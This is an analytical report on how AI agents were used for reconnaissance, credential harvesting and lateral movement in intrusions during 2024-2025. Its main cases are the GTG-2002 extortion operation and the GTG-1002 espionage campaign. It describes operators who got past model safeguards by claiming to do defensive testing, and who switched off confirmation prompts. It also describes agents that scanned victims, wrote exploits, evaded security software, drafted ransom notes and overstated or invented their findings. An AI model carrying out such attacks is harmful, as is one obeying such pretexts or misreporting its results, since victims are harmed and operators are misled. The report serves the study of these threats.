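# AI automation of reconnaissance and lateral movement in cyber operations, 2024 to 2025

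## The phases of a network intrusion and what it means to automate one

A network intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data, extort money or stop the systems from working. Intruders proceed in phases. In reconnaissance, they gather information about a target from outside its network. In lateral movement, once inside, they move from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. For decades people did most of this work by hand, with software to help at particular steps. In 2024 and 2025 some intruders, including groups linked to states, began to pass it to AI systems built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first they mostly asked for advice. By late 2025 AI companies and security firms were describing operations in which a model itself mapped networks, tested stolen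 passwords and moved between machines. One was GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that November.

Security analysts describe intrusions using the terms of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real attacks. Its top-level categories are tactics, which are the goals behind attackers' actions, such as obtaining passwords. MITRE lists 15 tactics for ordinary business networks, one more than before April 2026, when it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Reports from 2024 and 2025 use the older name.

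### One intrusion from start to finish

Norlake Freight is an invented company with 900 employees and warehouses in four countries. A criminal group targets it because it loses money every hour its shipping is stopped.

The group reads Norlake's website, its job adverts and the social media profiles of its staff. It looks up the company's internet-facing machines in public databases of scan results and may probe a few of them itself. MITRE calls all of this Reconnaissance, which covers both active probing and passive collection of facts about the target's staff, machines and organisation. Most of it leaves no trace in Norlake's logs. The group then rents servers and registers a web address that resembles the company's, which MITRE calls Resource Development.

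A warehouse manager types her password into a fake login page, and the group uses it to sign in as her. This gives the group Initial Access, the first foothold inside the target's systems. Other intruders get in with an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. The most valuable exploits work against a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. Once inside, the group runs its own program (Execution), makes sure the program survives a restart (Persistence), and connects it to the rented servers to send it instructions (Command and Control).

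The intruders are now inside a network they do not know, so they list the machines they can reach, the services on them, the accounts, and each account's permissions. Norlake, like many companies, manages accounts and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory, so much of this information is in one place. MITRE calls this phase Discovery and describes its purpose as "post-compromise" information gathering. The term internal discovery distinguishes it from information gathering outside the network, because many authors call both reconnaissance. Outside reconnaissance deals largely in public text, which a chatbot with a search tool can collect, but for internal discovery an AI system needs live access to somebody's network, where every query may set off an alarm.

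In a shared folder, the group finds a script that contains the password of a maintenance account. This step is Credential Access in ATT&CK and is usually called credential harvesting in incident reports, meaning the collection of passwords, keys and tokens that open further systems. The maintenance account has administrator rights on the warehouse servers, which gives the group more rights than it had from its initial foothold (Privilege Escalation). The group signs in to one server after another (Lateral Movement) and on each it looks around and collects credentials again, a loop of discovery, harvesting and movement that in practice makes up the middle of an intrusion.

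On the ninth day, the group reaches the customer database and the backups. It gathers the files it wants (Collection), copies them out of the network (Exfiltration) and encrypts the shipping system on a Friday night (Impact). Throughout the intrusion, it tries to pass for ordinary staff and keep alarms from going off, aims that MITRE now classifies as Stealth and Defense Impairment.

According to O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi*, ATT&CK prescribes no order for these tactics because attackers change the sequence to suit the target and their own skills and resources. The older Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has a fixed order: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious file or tool), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. It has no separate stage for lateral movement, which limits what studies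 built on it can show.

### Months of preparation, hours of effect: Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. Power returned after about six hours. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the three attacks occurred within 30 minutes of one another, and "multiple external humans" operated the breakers remotely. A 2021 update to the alert attributed the operation to Russian state hackers.

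The preparation took far longer. The fullest reconstruction is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. The intruders gained access more than six months before the outage by sending staff Office documents that carried malware. They then stole credentials, escalated their privileges and moved through the office networks until they found the remote connections into the control systems. Each of the three companies used a different system to manage distribution, and the intruders had to learn them all. SANS and E-ISAC judged this long study of the environment to be the intruders' greatest strength, ahead of their tools or technical expertise.

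Estimates of the attack's length differ because sources date its start differently. SANS and E-ISAC date it from March 2015, about nine months before the outage. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), written for the US Department of Energy, puts the likely first access as far back as May 2014, 575 days before the outage. The evidence for the earlier date is weaker. It relies on an email that reached one of the distributors during a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration, and the email's arrival does not establish that the intruders used the same foothold in December 2015. They also may not have been active throughout the months in which they had access. Still, by either date, they spent months inside the networks, much of that time on internal discovery, to cause an outage that lasted hours.

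### Automation before language models

Parts of this work have been automated since the 1990s. A network scanner sends a probe to each address in a range and records which machines respond and which services they offer. A vulnerability scanner compares those responses with a list of known flaws. Some scanning services cover the whole internet continuously and publish the results, so an intruder can look up a target's exposed machines without probing them.

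Tools that compute attack paths also automated the planning of lateral movement within a network, which a skilled person previously did by hand. BloodHound, which three security researchers released in 2016, treats Active Directory as a graph. Accounts, groups and machines are the points, and a line joins two points where control of one gives some control of the other, as when an account belongs to a group or a group administers a server. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the fewest steps from a given account to one that controls the entire directory. Defenders use the same software to find and close these routes.

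MITRE's Caldera goes further and carries out the steps. Defenders use this free system to attack their own networks and test their alarms. Each action in its library requires certain facts, such as a machine name or a password, and produces new facts when it succeeds. A planner picks an action whose requirements are met, runs it, stores the new facts and picks again. Caldera can therefore chain discovery, credential harvesting and lateral movement without a human operator, if someone has written every action beforehand and the results come back in the expected form.

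In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through networks without an operator directing it. Its makers, whom the US and British governments later identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. On each machine it reached, it collected credentials, looked for other machines and copied itself to them, using either those credentials or exploits for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. It then made the machine's data unusable. Whole company networks went down within hours, many of them far from Ukraine. Automated lateral movement is therefore older than the language models that now attempt it. But NotPetya used the same few methods everywhere and stopped where they failed. It also could not tell valuable servers from worthless ones, though its makers did not need it to because they wanted to destroy everything.

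### What an AI agent adds

Scanners, Caldera and NotPetya work only in situations that their developers anticipated. Suppose that Norlake runs a stock-control program that a former employee wrote, with a manual in Portuguese and error messages that appear in no database. A scanner would report an unknown service, while a person could read the manual, try something, read the error and try something else. A language model can do this too, because it can process almost any text and make a new plan when one fails. Attackers faced this kind of problem with the Ukrainian distributors' three unfamiliar control systems, and no fixed script of the time would have solved it.

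A language model by itself only turns text into text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it uses tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested one such loop at Google DeepMind on 50 hacking puzzles, each with a hidden string of text to find. A controller program gave the model a description of the puzzle, then ran each command the model wrote and returned the output, until the model found the string or had used 30 turns. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50. It often got the syntax of a command wrong or invented options, and sometimes it kept trying small variations on an approach that had already failed. Later models are far more capable, but they still work in this kind of loop.

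The software around the model is the agent framework, also called a scaffold or harness. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, divides an agent into the model and four supporting parts. Perception turns scan results, logs and program code into a form the model can process. Memory holds general security knowledge and what the agent has learned about the current target. Planning breaks the goal into steps, and the action part runs the tools. A coding agent is built to write and run code. Software companies sell coding agents to programmers, but an agent that can run commands on a computer can also run a scanner or sign in to a server.

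Connecting models to tools used to require separate software for each pairing. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, replaced this with a common format. A small server in front of each tool, whether a calendar or a network scanner, lists the tool's operations and the inputs each one needs. The framework passes this list to the model, which requests an operation by name and receives the result as text.

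### Three roles and three measures of autonomy

An AI system can take part in an intrusion in quite different ways, and the word "AI-powered" covers all of them.

- **Adviser.** The model answers questions and a person does everything on the network. One of Norlake's intruders pastes in a list of services and asks which of them deserves attention.
- **Operator under direction.** The agent runs the tools itself, on tasks that a person sets one at a time. The person has it map a group of servers, reads the result and decides what comes next.
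- **Orchestrator.** One agent divides the goal into tasks, gives them to other agents and combines what they return. A person may do little more than name the target and approve certain steps.

One campaign can mix these roles, with an agent that runs internal discovery alone and a person who takes over for the exfiltration.

Autonomy needs to be measured separately, and there are at least three measures: the share of actions the AI takes, the share of decisions it makes, and how long it works unattended. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the Norlake intrusion consisted of 1,000 actions, of which an AI agent took 995. The other five were a person's approvals at authorisation gates, the points where an operation waits for human consent. The person approved the first probes, the use of the stolen password, the move to the servers, the copying of data and the encryption.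 The AI would have taken 99.5% of the actions but made none of the decisions to escalate. How long it worked unattended would depend on when the approvals came. Evenly spaced gates would leave it alone for 199 actions at a time, while five approvals on the first day would leave it alone for the remaining eight days.

The share of actions is the easiest of these figures to quote and to inflate. A scan of 10,000 addresses is one action if you count commands and 10,000 if you count connections. Counting decisions avoids this problem but requires judging which choices matter, since Norlake's agent also chose which machine to examine next hundreds of times. Counting approvals treats a person who studied the plan for an hour the same as one who clicked "yes" without reading it. Hours of unattended work can include hours when the agent was stuck. No single figure is enough to show how automated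 an intrusion was. NotPetya, for example, took every action after its release unattended, but its developers had fixed all of its decisions in advance.

### Where automation saves the most

Attackers gain most from automating the phases of an intrusion that take the most skill and labour, and little from automating those that were already easy. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI in this field is a sharp drop in the skill and labour that attacks require. Complex attacks have needed rare skills and months of work, which kept them in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI makes the most demanding phases easy, more people can attempt such attacks, and the well-funded groups can attempt more of them.

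To find which phases took the most time and money, the researchers chose 13 attacks from 2010 onwards that had exceptional impact, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine and NotPetya. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated how many working days and how much money a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

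| Kill Chain phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they look like averages over all 13 attacks, although the paper's wording suggests that each covers only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck. If they are averages over all 13, an AI that did all the reconnaissance for free would save an attacker about 19% of the cost, doing the same for installation would save 3%, and halving the cost of weaponisation would save about 18%.

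One or two people made the estimates for each attack. The attacks were famous ones, and several used custom-made malware; an ordinary extortion gang buys its tools and would spend its working days differently. The survey also covers little of lateral movement, which has no stage in the Kill Chain. The paper lists network reconnaissance and the discovery of network credentials under reconnaissance, but puts attacks on remote services and on the servers that run Active Directory under installation. So the figures support the claim that finding things out takes a lot of work, as it did in Ukraine, but they leave unclear how much work it takes to move between machines. Working days are also an incomplete measure of that phase, because they don't capture the advantage an intruder gains by crossing a network in minutes and leaving defenders less time to react.

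### What each kind of evidence can observe

Investigators see only part of an intrusion. SANS and E-ISAC had no reports of observed reconnaissance before the Ukrainian attack, but inferred from the attack's coordination that some must have taken place. They also noted that attackers usually develop their tools on their own systems, where victims' investigators find little. The American team behind the CISA alert interviewed staff at six organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. AI agents make investigation harder because a login looks much the same in a server's records whether a person or a model made it. The company that runs the model can tell the difference, but may not be able to see the victim's network.

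| Kind of evidence | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports: AI companies' accounts of misuse, drawn from the traffic to their own models | People's instructions, the model's replies and its requests to tools; hence the division of labour | Work done with other models or by hand; effects on the victim that never came back to the model as text |
| Malware analysis | The program's code, including any instructions to a model written into it | Whether anybody used it, and how well the model's answers worked on a real victim |
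| Incident response | Logins, commands, files and their timing on the victim's machines | Outside reconnaissance; often, whether a person or an agent gave a command |
| The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA | Scored success at finding and repairing software flaws | Internal discovery and lateral movement, which were not part of the contest |
| Experiments in a cyber range, a simulated network built for training or testing attacks | Every action and result, over repeated runs | Much of the disorder of a real network, and often any active defender |
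| Authorised tests on live systems | Performance against real machines and real defences | What an attacker would do without the agreed limits and the testers' supervision |

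## What AI providers reported about hackers' use of their models, February 2024 to August 2025

During 2024, AI providers mostly caught hackers who asked chatbots for advice and did the work on the network themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had handed much of that work to a coding agent. The published cases show a change, but each provider could see only the use of its own models and chose which cases to publish.

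### Five state-linked groups

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that they had cut off five hacking groups' access to AI models. The groups had ties to four governments. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) together describe what each group wanted to use the models for. The group names used here are Microsoft's.

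| Group | Linked to | Research with the model | Other help from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Satellite communication, radar imaging | Basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Think tanks and experts on North Korea, publicly known software flaws | Basic scripts, troubleshooting, text probably meant for phishing emails |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Ways for malware to avoid detection | Software development, troubleshooting, phishing emails |
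| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Companies, technologies, flaws, security tools | Scripts, debugging, translation, text probably meant for phishing, commands for use after a break-in |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Intelligence agencies, prominent people, other hacking groups | Fixing errors in code, translating technical papers |

Most of this activity is preparation. Charcoal Typhoon asked for commands that would give it deeper access to a system, which is the clearest sign of work inside a victim's network. Microsoft describes even that group's use of the models as a "limited exploration".

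Microsoft classed many of the requests as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", a category broad enough to mislead. Emerald Sleet's search for experts on North Korea fits the ordinary meaning of reconnaissance, because the group sends deceptive emails to such people. Forest Blizzard asked about radar imaging, a technology with possible uses in the war in Ukraine, rather than about an organisation it meant to break into. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's queries to the use of a search engine.

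Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI found a new method of attack. Microsoft said their joint research had identified no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what hackers could already do with public tools that contain no AI. This was consistent with its earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts.

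### Broader surveys, similar findings

OpenAI described three more hacking cases that autumn in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). In one, SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, had sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff. After a tip in May 2024, OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. OpenAI lists 12 examples of the group's requests and classes five as reconnaissance, including questions about flaws in various applications and about how people build scanners that cover the whole internet. In others, the group sought ways into a car manufacturer's systems or asked which email themes would interest government employees.

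CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the small computers that control pumps and other industrial equipment. It had recently attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania and disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group asked ChatGPT to list electricity companies in Jordan, industrial routers commonly used there, and default passwords for particular devices. Four of the 17 requests that OpenAI lists were about credential harvesting, or getting passwords out of a computer, which OpenAI classes as activity after a compromise. The group asked for explanations in those four requests and would have had to do the harvesting itself.

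The Iranian group STORM-0817 was still building its tools when it used ChatGPT. It asked the model to help debug Android spyware and to write the server software that would receive the stolen data. It also asked for a program to collect the followers of Instagram accounts, which it apparently tested on an Iranian journalist critical of the government, and had the model translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity staff into Persian. Investigators working for victims seldom see tools this early, but OpenAI could because the group pasted unfinished code into ChatGPT.

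OpenAI found that hackers and propagandists most often used its models in an "intermediate phase", after they had acquired accounts and internet access but before they released a finished product such as malware. In the three hacking cases, it did not find that the model had given any group a capability the group could not have obtained elsewhere.

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers many more groups. A Google spokesperson told the trade publication TechTarget that the research ran over the course of 2024. Google's analysts, with help from a language model, examined what known government-backed hackers had typed into the web version of its chatbot, Gemini. They found groups from more than 20 countries, including more than 20 groups from China, more than ten from Iran, nine from North Korea and three from Russia. The Iranian groups used Gemini the most, and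 one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian use. It researched individual defence experts as well as organisations. North Korean hackers asked about companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, and some questions were about organisations that the same group had already tried to attack.

Chinese groups asked for help with managing Active Directory, finding the machines that administrators used, secretly installing a program on every computer in a network, and recording passwords on a server. Google compared the groups to an IT administrator trying to streamline or automate routine tasks, but noted that hackers could use the same answers for lateral movement, privilege escalation and exfiltration. The questions suggest that the groups had access to someone's network or expected to get it. They still had to apply the answers there themselves.

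Google distinguished between hackers using a model to speed up their own campaigns and hackers instructing a model or agent to take the malicious action. The "overwhelming majority" of what it observed was the first kind. It concluded that AI was useful to hackers but "not yet the game-changer" that some people portrayed. For skilled hackers, it compared the models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two software packages that security testers and criminals both use to run attacks. It said the models could help less skilled hackers learn faster.

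The details that OpenAI and Google published support their finding that the models gave hackers no novel capability, since hackers could have answered most of their questions with a search engine or a programming forum. But Google also found that AI let hackers "move faster and at higher volume", and an attacker can save time on a laborious phase such as reconnaissance without learning anything new. None of the three companies measured how much time the models saved. Later in the year, Google (2025) revised its assessment because hackers had begun to deploy malware that itself used AI.

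### Nine months against Vietnamese infrastructure

In August 2025 Anthropic published two cases that went further. The shorter account in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) concerns a Chinese hacker or group that used Claude for nine months in a campaign against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Anthropic based the attribution on the actor's methods, use of Chinese and choice of targets, which matched China's interests in the region. The actor appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and systems for managing agriculture.

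The actor used Claude to help with 12 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then listed. For reconnaissance, the actor had Claude write tools to scan ranges of Vietnamese internet addresses, and then analyse the results. The actor also used Claude to improve credential harvesting, implement exploits for privilege escalation and plan lateral movement. Anthropic describes the model's roles as technical adviser, code developer, security analyst and operational consultant. Its account does not describe Claude running the tools on a victim's machines or moving between them.

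The figure of 12 out of 14 counts the tactics in which the actor used Claude, and would be the same whether Claude answered one question about a tactic or did all the work in it. Even so, the case differs from those in the earlier reports, in which a group typically brought the model a handful of unrelated problems. This actor consulted Claude throughout a long campaign, including on how to move from one machine to the next.

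### GTG-2002: a coding agent inside the network

The longer case concerns an actor Anthropic calls GTG-2002 and describes as a criminal who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it. Nothing in the case suggests state involvement. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a version of Linux made for security testing. Anthropic and some security researchers call this way of working "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a model writes software from loose instructions.

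The operator began by writing a file of standing instructions, which Claude Code used as context in every session. The operator used the file to misrepresent the work as legitimate security testing, set out preferred methods and priority targets, and tell the agent to keep logs.

For reconnaissance, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the machines through which staff connect to an organisation's network from outside, and picked out vulnerable ones. Its scripts sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic reports "high success rates" for this work but gives no figure. The operator chose targets opportunistically from organisations that turned up in the scans and in public sources.

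Once it had access, the agent scanned the internal network and identified the most important machines, including database servers and domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. It extracted several sets of credentials and analysed them. Anthropic is less definite about lateral movement. It writes in one place that Claude could "pivot through networks", but in its summary of this phase it says the model provided "guidance" for privilege escalation and lateral movement, which would mean the operator carried out those steps. Claude Code also altered the operator's tools so that security software would not recognise them, and made further changes when the first versions failed.

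The agent then went through the stolen files, which included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents under US arms-export controls. Victims included a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. The operator did not encrypt anything, relying solely on the threat to publish the data. Claude Code analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited their budgets, employee numbers and the regulators who might punish them. The notes gave deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic puts the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, but says in another that they "occasionally" exceeded $500,000. It does not report whether anyone paid.

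### Did the AI make strategic decisions?

Anthropic claims that the operation used Claude Code to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how best to penetrate networks, which data to take, and how to frame the extortion demands. Tactical decisions here would be about how to carry out the next step, and strategic ones about whom to attack, why, and when to stop.

The claim is strongest for tactics, though the operator had decided much in advance. Anthropic's illustration of the standing instructions includes sections on finding user accounts, harvesting credentials and exploring a network, as well as a seven-step checklist for every new network, from reconnaissance to keeping access. Some steps were compulsory, so Anthropic's description of the file as "simply a preferential guide" is only partly fair. Still, no checklist could have told the agent which server mattered in a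 hospital's network, or what to do when a tool stopped working, so the agent must have made many such choices itself. Anthropic's illustration of a session also lists the tool's confirmation prompts as switched off, which suggests that the agent could run commands without waiting for approval each time.

The evidence that the agent made strategic decisions is much thinner. Anthropic illustrates the case with simulated documents instead of the originals, so their exact wording is weak evidence, but they consistently show a person setting the goals. The operator supplies access details for a company, makes a government financial institution the main focus, asks for its financial systems and citizens' records, and tells the agent to move on to another victim when it has finished. The simulated "profit plan" for one victim offers four ways to make money: extort the organisation, sell its data,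 threaten individual donors, or combine these. It then recommends one, but leaves the choice to the operator. If the operator accepted every recommendation, the agent was in effect making the decisions, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the operator overruled it.

Three months later, Anthropic described the case differently in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It wrote that the "vibe hacking" intrusions had begun with compromised VPNs and that people had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Anthropic was showing how much further GTG-1002 had gone, so it had a reason to stress the human role in November, just as it had a reason to stress the model's role in August. Neither description gives the number of human approvals or the length of time the agent worked alone.

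The two descriptions are consistent if the agent chose its own steps within tasks that a person set. In that case, Claude Code carried out scanning, internal discovery and credential harvesting under human direction, and advised on extortion. This went far beyond the chatbot questions of 2024, because the model now acted on victims' networks. But the phrase "strategic decisions" overstates the model's role as described in Anthropic's own account.

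### What providers can see, and what they miss

Provider reports are the best evidence of what the hacker did and what the model did. Investigators at a company attacked by GTG-2002 might have found the logins and the copied files, but probably not the standing instructions, the operator's requests or the profit plan, all of which passed through Anthropic's systems. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic also used the rate of the agent's requests to its tools, several a second at the peak, as evidence that a model and not a person was doing the work. It published no such rates for GTG-2002.

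Providers cannot see how hackers use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, apparently from China, who seem to have used or tried to use another American laboratory's models as well as OpenAI's. Google saw little activity from Russian state hackers on Gemini and could not tell why. It suggested that they might be avoiding Western-controlled platforms by using Russian products or running models on their own machines, or that they might prefer another Western model. Low use of Gemini is therefore poor evidence of low use of AI. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement in August that its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models" is a guess, though a plausible one.

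Providers also have trouble recognising hackers. A question about Active Directory looks the same whether it comes from an intruder or an administrator, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive. The early reports avoided this problem by starting from hackers whom somebody had already identified. Microsoft traced the five groups of February 2024 through infrastructure it knew they used, OpenAI found all three of its October cases after tips, and Google looked for groups it already tracked. A new group with unfamiliar infrastructure could have asked the same questions unnoticed. Anthropic found both of its August cases through ad hoc threat hunting, in which analysts search for suspicious activity, and afterwards built automatic detection for such behaviour.

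It is even harder to tell from a provider's records what happened to the victims. Anthropic therefore worded both August cases carefully, writing that the criminal "potentially" affected 17 organisations and that the Chinese actor "appears" to have compromised the Vietnamese ones. An agent's own account of its success is also weak evidence. In the November case, Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. Outside researchers can check little of this, because Anthropic named none of GTG-2002's victims and replaced the original prompts with simulated ones.

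These reports don't show how common such operations were. Microsoft chose its five groups as examples of behaviour that the industry should track. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Google studied a chat website, where a hacker can only ask questions and copy the answers, while GTG-2002 used a coding agent that could run commands. Some of the apparent progress from adviser to operator between January and August 2025 may therefore come from the choice of product and case. The reports do establish that at least one criminal was using AI as an operator by mid-2025.

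## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign of September 2025, phase by phase

Within weeks of publishing the GTG-2002 case, Anthropic detected a campaign in which an AI agent worked with far less human direction. The company calls the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic writes in its full report that it confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, spoke to the press about the case, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four, or about 13% of the targets.

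Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified about the campaign in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm, then spent ten days investigating and banning accounts. The group could therefore use Claude for at most three and a half weeks after that activity. Graham based the attribution on the infrastructure the group used to reach Claude, its choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese working day and public holidays. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told the Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of smearing China.

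### The framework

Before the campaign, the operators built an agent framework that let them start an attack by entering a target and clicking a button. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took the most human labour (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

Anthropic found that the group used network scanners, password crackers, database attack tools and software analysis tools, nearly all of them open-source and familiar to security testers. The group wrote little malware of its own, and its custom work went into connecting these tools and a web browser to Claude through several Model Context Protocol servers.

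An orchestrating layer above the tools divided the attack on each target into small tasks, such as checking one server for flaws or testing one set of credentials. It gave each task to a sub-agent, a separate instance of Claude with its own instructions, and used the results to set the next tasks. It also recorded what the sub-agents had found and how far each operation had got, so an operator could stop work on a target and resume days later without reconstructing anything.

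Anthropic describes the campaign's orchestration in two ways that don't quite match. In one passage, Claude breaks the attack into tasks for its sub-agents. In another, Claude carries out technical actions while "orchestration logic" keeps the state, moves the attack from phase to phase and combines the results. The second passage seems to describe a conventional program that people wrote beforehand and that called on Claude at each step. If so, the operators had set the order of the phases before the campaign began, and Claude made choices only within individual tasks. The descriptions could both be accurate if a program managed the phases and one instance of Claude planned the work within them. Anthropic published a simplified diagram of the system but none of the code, so outsiders can't tell how much of the planning Claude did.

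### From a name to a foothold

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, and human operators played the main role only in the first. They chose the organisations to attack and entered them into the framework. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude examined several targets at once and kept the information about each separate. It catalogued their systems, studied how users signed in and noted possible weaknesses. On some targets it recorded hundreds of services. According to Anthropic, the operators gave it no guidance during this work and read the results afterward. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude returned a list of everything it had found on a target and did not test for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the list.

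The third phase was exploitation, for which Anthropic gives a timed example. Claude scanned a target, listed its services and identified a flaw in one of them. It researched the flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and produced a report. An operator read the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to gain initial access, listed internal services and found administrative interfaces. Claude spent one to four hours on this sequence, and the operator spent two to ten minutes.

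In this example the approval comes later than in Klein's account. Claude had found the flaw, written the exploit and tested it before the operator stepped in. The test sent something to the target and watched for a response, so Claude was interfering with the victim's system before anyone had approved exploitation. Requiring approval at that point lets a person decide whether to enter the network, but it is too late to prevent a noisy test from setting off an alarm. The framework may have required approval twice, once after the list of systems and again after the working exploit.

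### Internal discovery and lateral movement

Anthropic's account lists some of the internal discovery under reconnaissance, although Claude could have done it only after a break-in. In one of the successful intrusions, Claude found the victim's internal services, mapped the network across several address ranges, and picked out the most valuable systems, including databases and workflow platforms (which schedule and run other programs). The operators left the model to work out which systems deserved attention, a job that used to require a skilled person.

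The fourth phase was credential harvesting and lateral movement. Claude queried internal services and extracted authentication certificates from the victim's configuration data. These certificates are files that prove a user's or program's identity, much as a password does. Claude then tried the credentials it had collected on the systems it had found, and worked out from the results which credential opened which service and with what rights. At Norlake Freight, the invented company introduced earlier, this would be the step from finding the maintenance password to learning that it opens the warehouse servers but not the payroll system.

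Testing credentials across services is laborious rather than difficult. Twenty credentials and 50 services make 1,000 combinations, and services word their refusals differently. A language model can use the wording to tell whether the password was wrong or was correct but the account lacked permission.

Claude used the working credentials to reach the victim's internal databases, logging systems, stores of packaged software, and APIs. At each stage it added to its map of the network and of who could access what. The main difference from NotPetya is that Claude chose each next system based on what it had discovered, a process Anthropic calls "self-directed".

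*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the group's techniques included SSH, a standard way to log in to a server remotely, and exploits against services inside the network. The group therefore did not rely on stolen credentials alone to move around. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement.

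Human decisions in this phase are harder to establish because Anthropic gives three different accounts of what people authorised. In its overview, people authorised the use of harvested credentials for lateral movement. In its description of the phase, Claude began to collect credentials after receiving authorisation. The summary that follows limits the human role to reviewing the credentials and authorising access to "particularly sensitive systems". The overview would mean that a person approved the move deeper into the network, while the summary would mean that Claude had much more autonomy, moving freely between ordinary systems and seeking approval only for the sensitive ones.

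Anthropic writes that Claude tested credentials without human direction. Testing a password on a server means logging in to that server, so Claude must already have signed in at least once with each working credential by the time an operator reviewed them. The operator's approval therefore governed what Claude did with its access.

Anthropic doesn't say how many machines or accounts Claude reached in any of the intrusions, and it gives no timing for lateral movement. Its timed example of exploitation ends with internal discovery, soon after the break-in, and its timed example of a database begins when Claude already has the credentials, so neither covers the hours and approvals in between. Anthropic's opening list of what the AI did includes privilege escalation, but in its account of the phases Claude only maps privileges and identifies powerful accounts. The systems it names are mostly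 databases and supporting services, and it doesn't mention Active Directory, so the case provides little evidence of how well an agent would have handled the office networks where many intruders move between Windows machines.

### Taking the data

Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase, when it collected and analysed data. In Anthropic's second timed example, it signed in to a database with harvested credentials, worked out how the database was organised, and extracted account details and scrambled passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account so that the group could return later. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness, and wrote a summary. The sequence took two to six hours. The operator spent five to 20 minutes reading the findings and approving what to exfiltrate.

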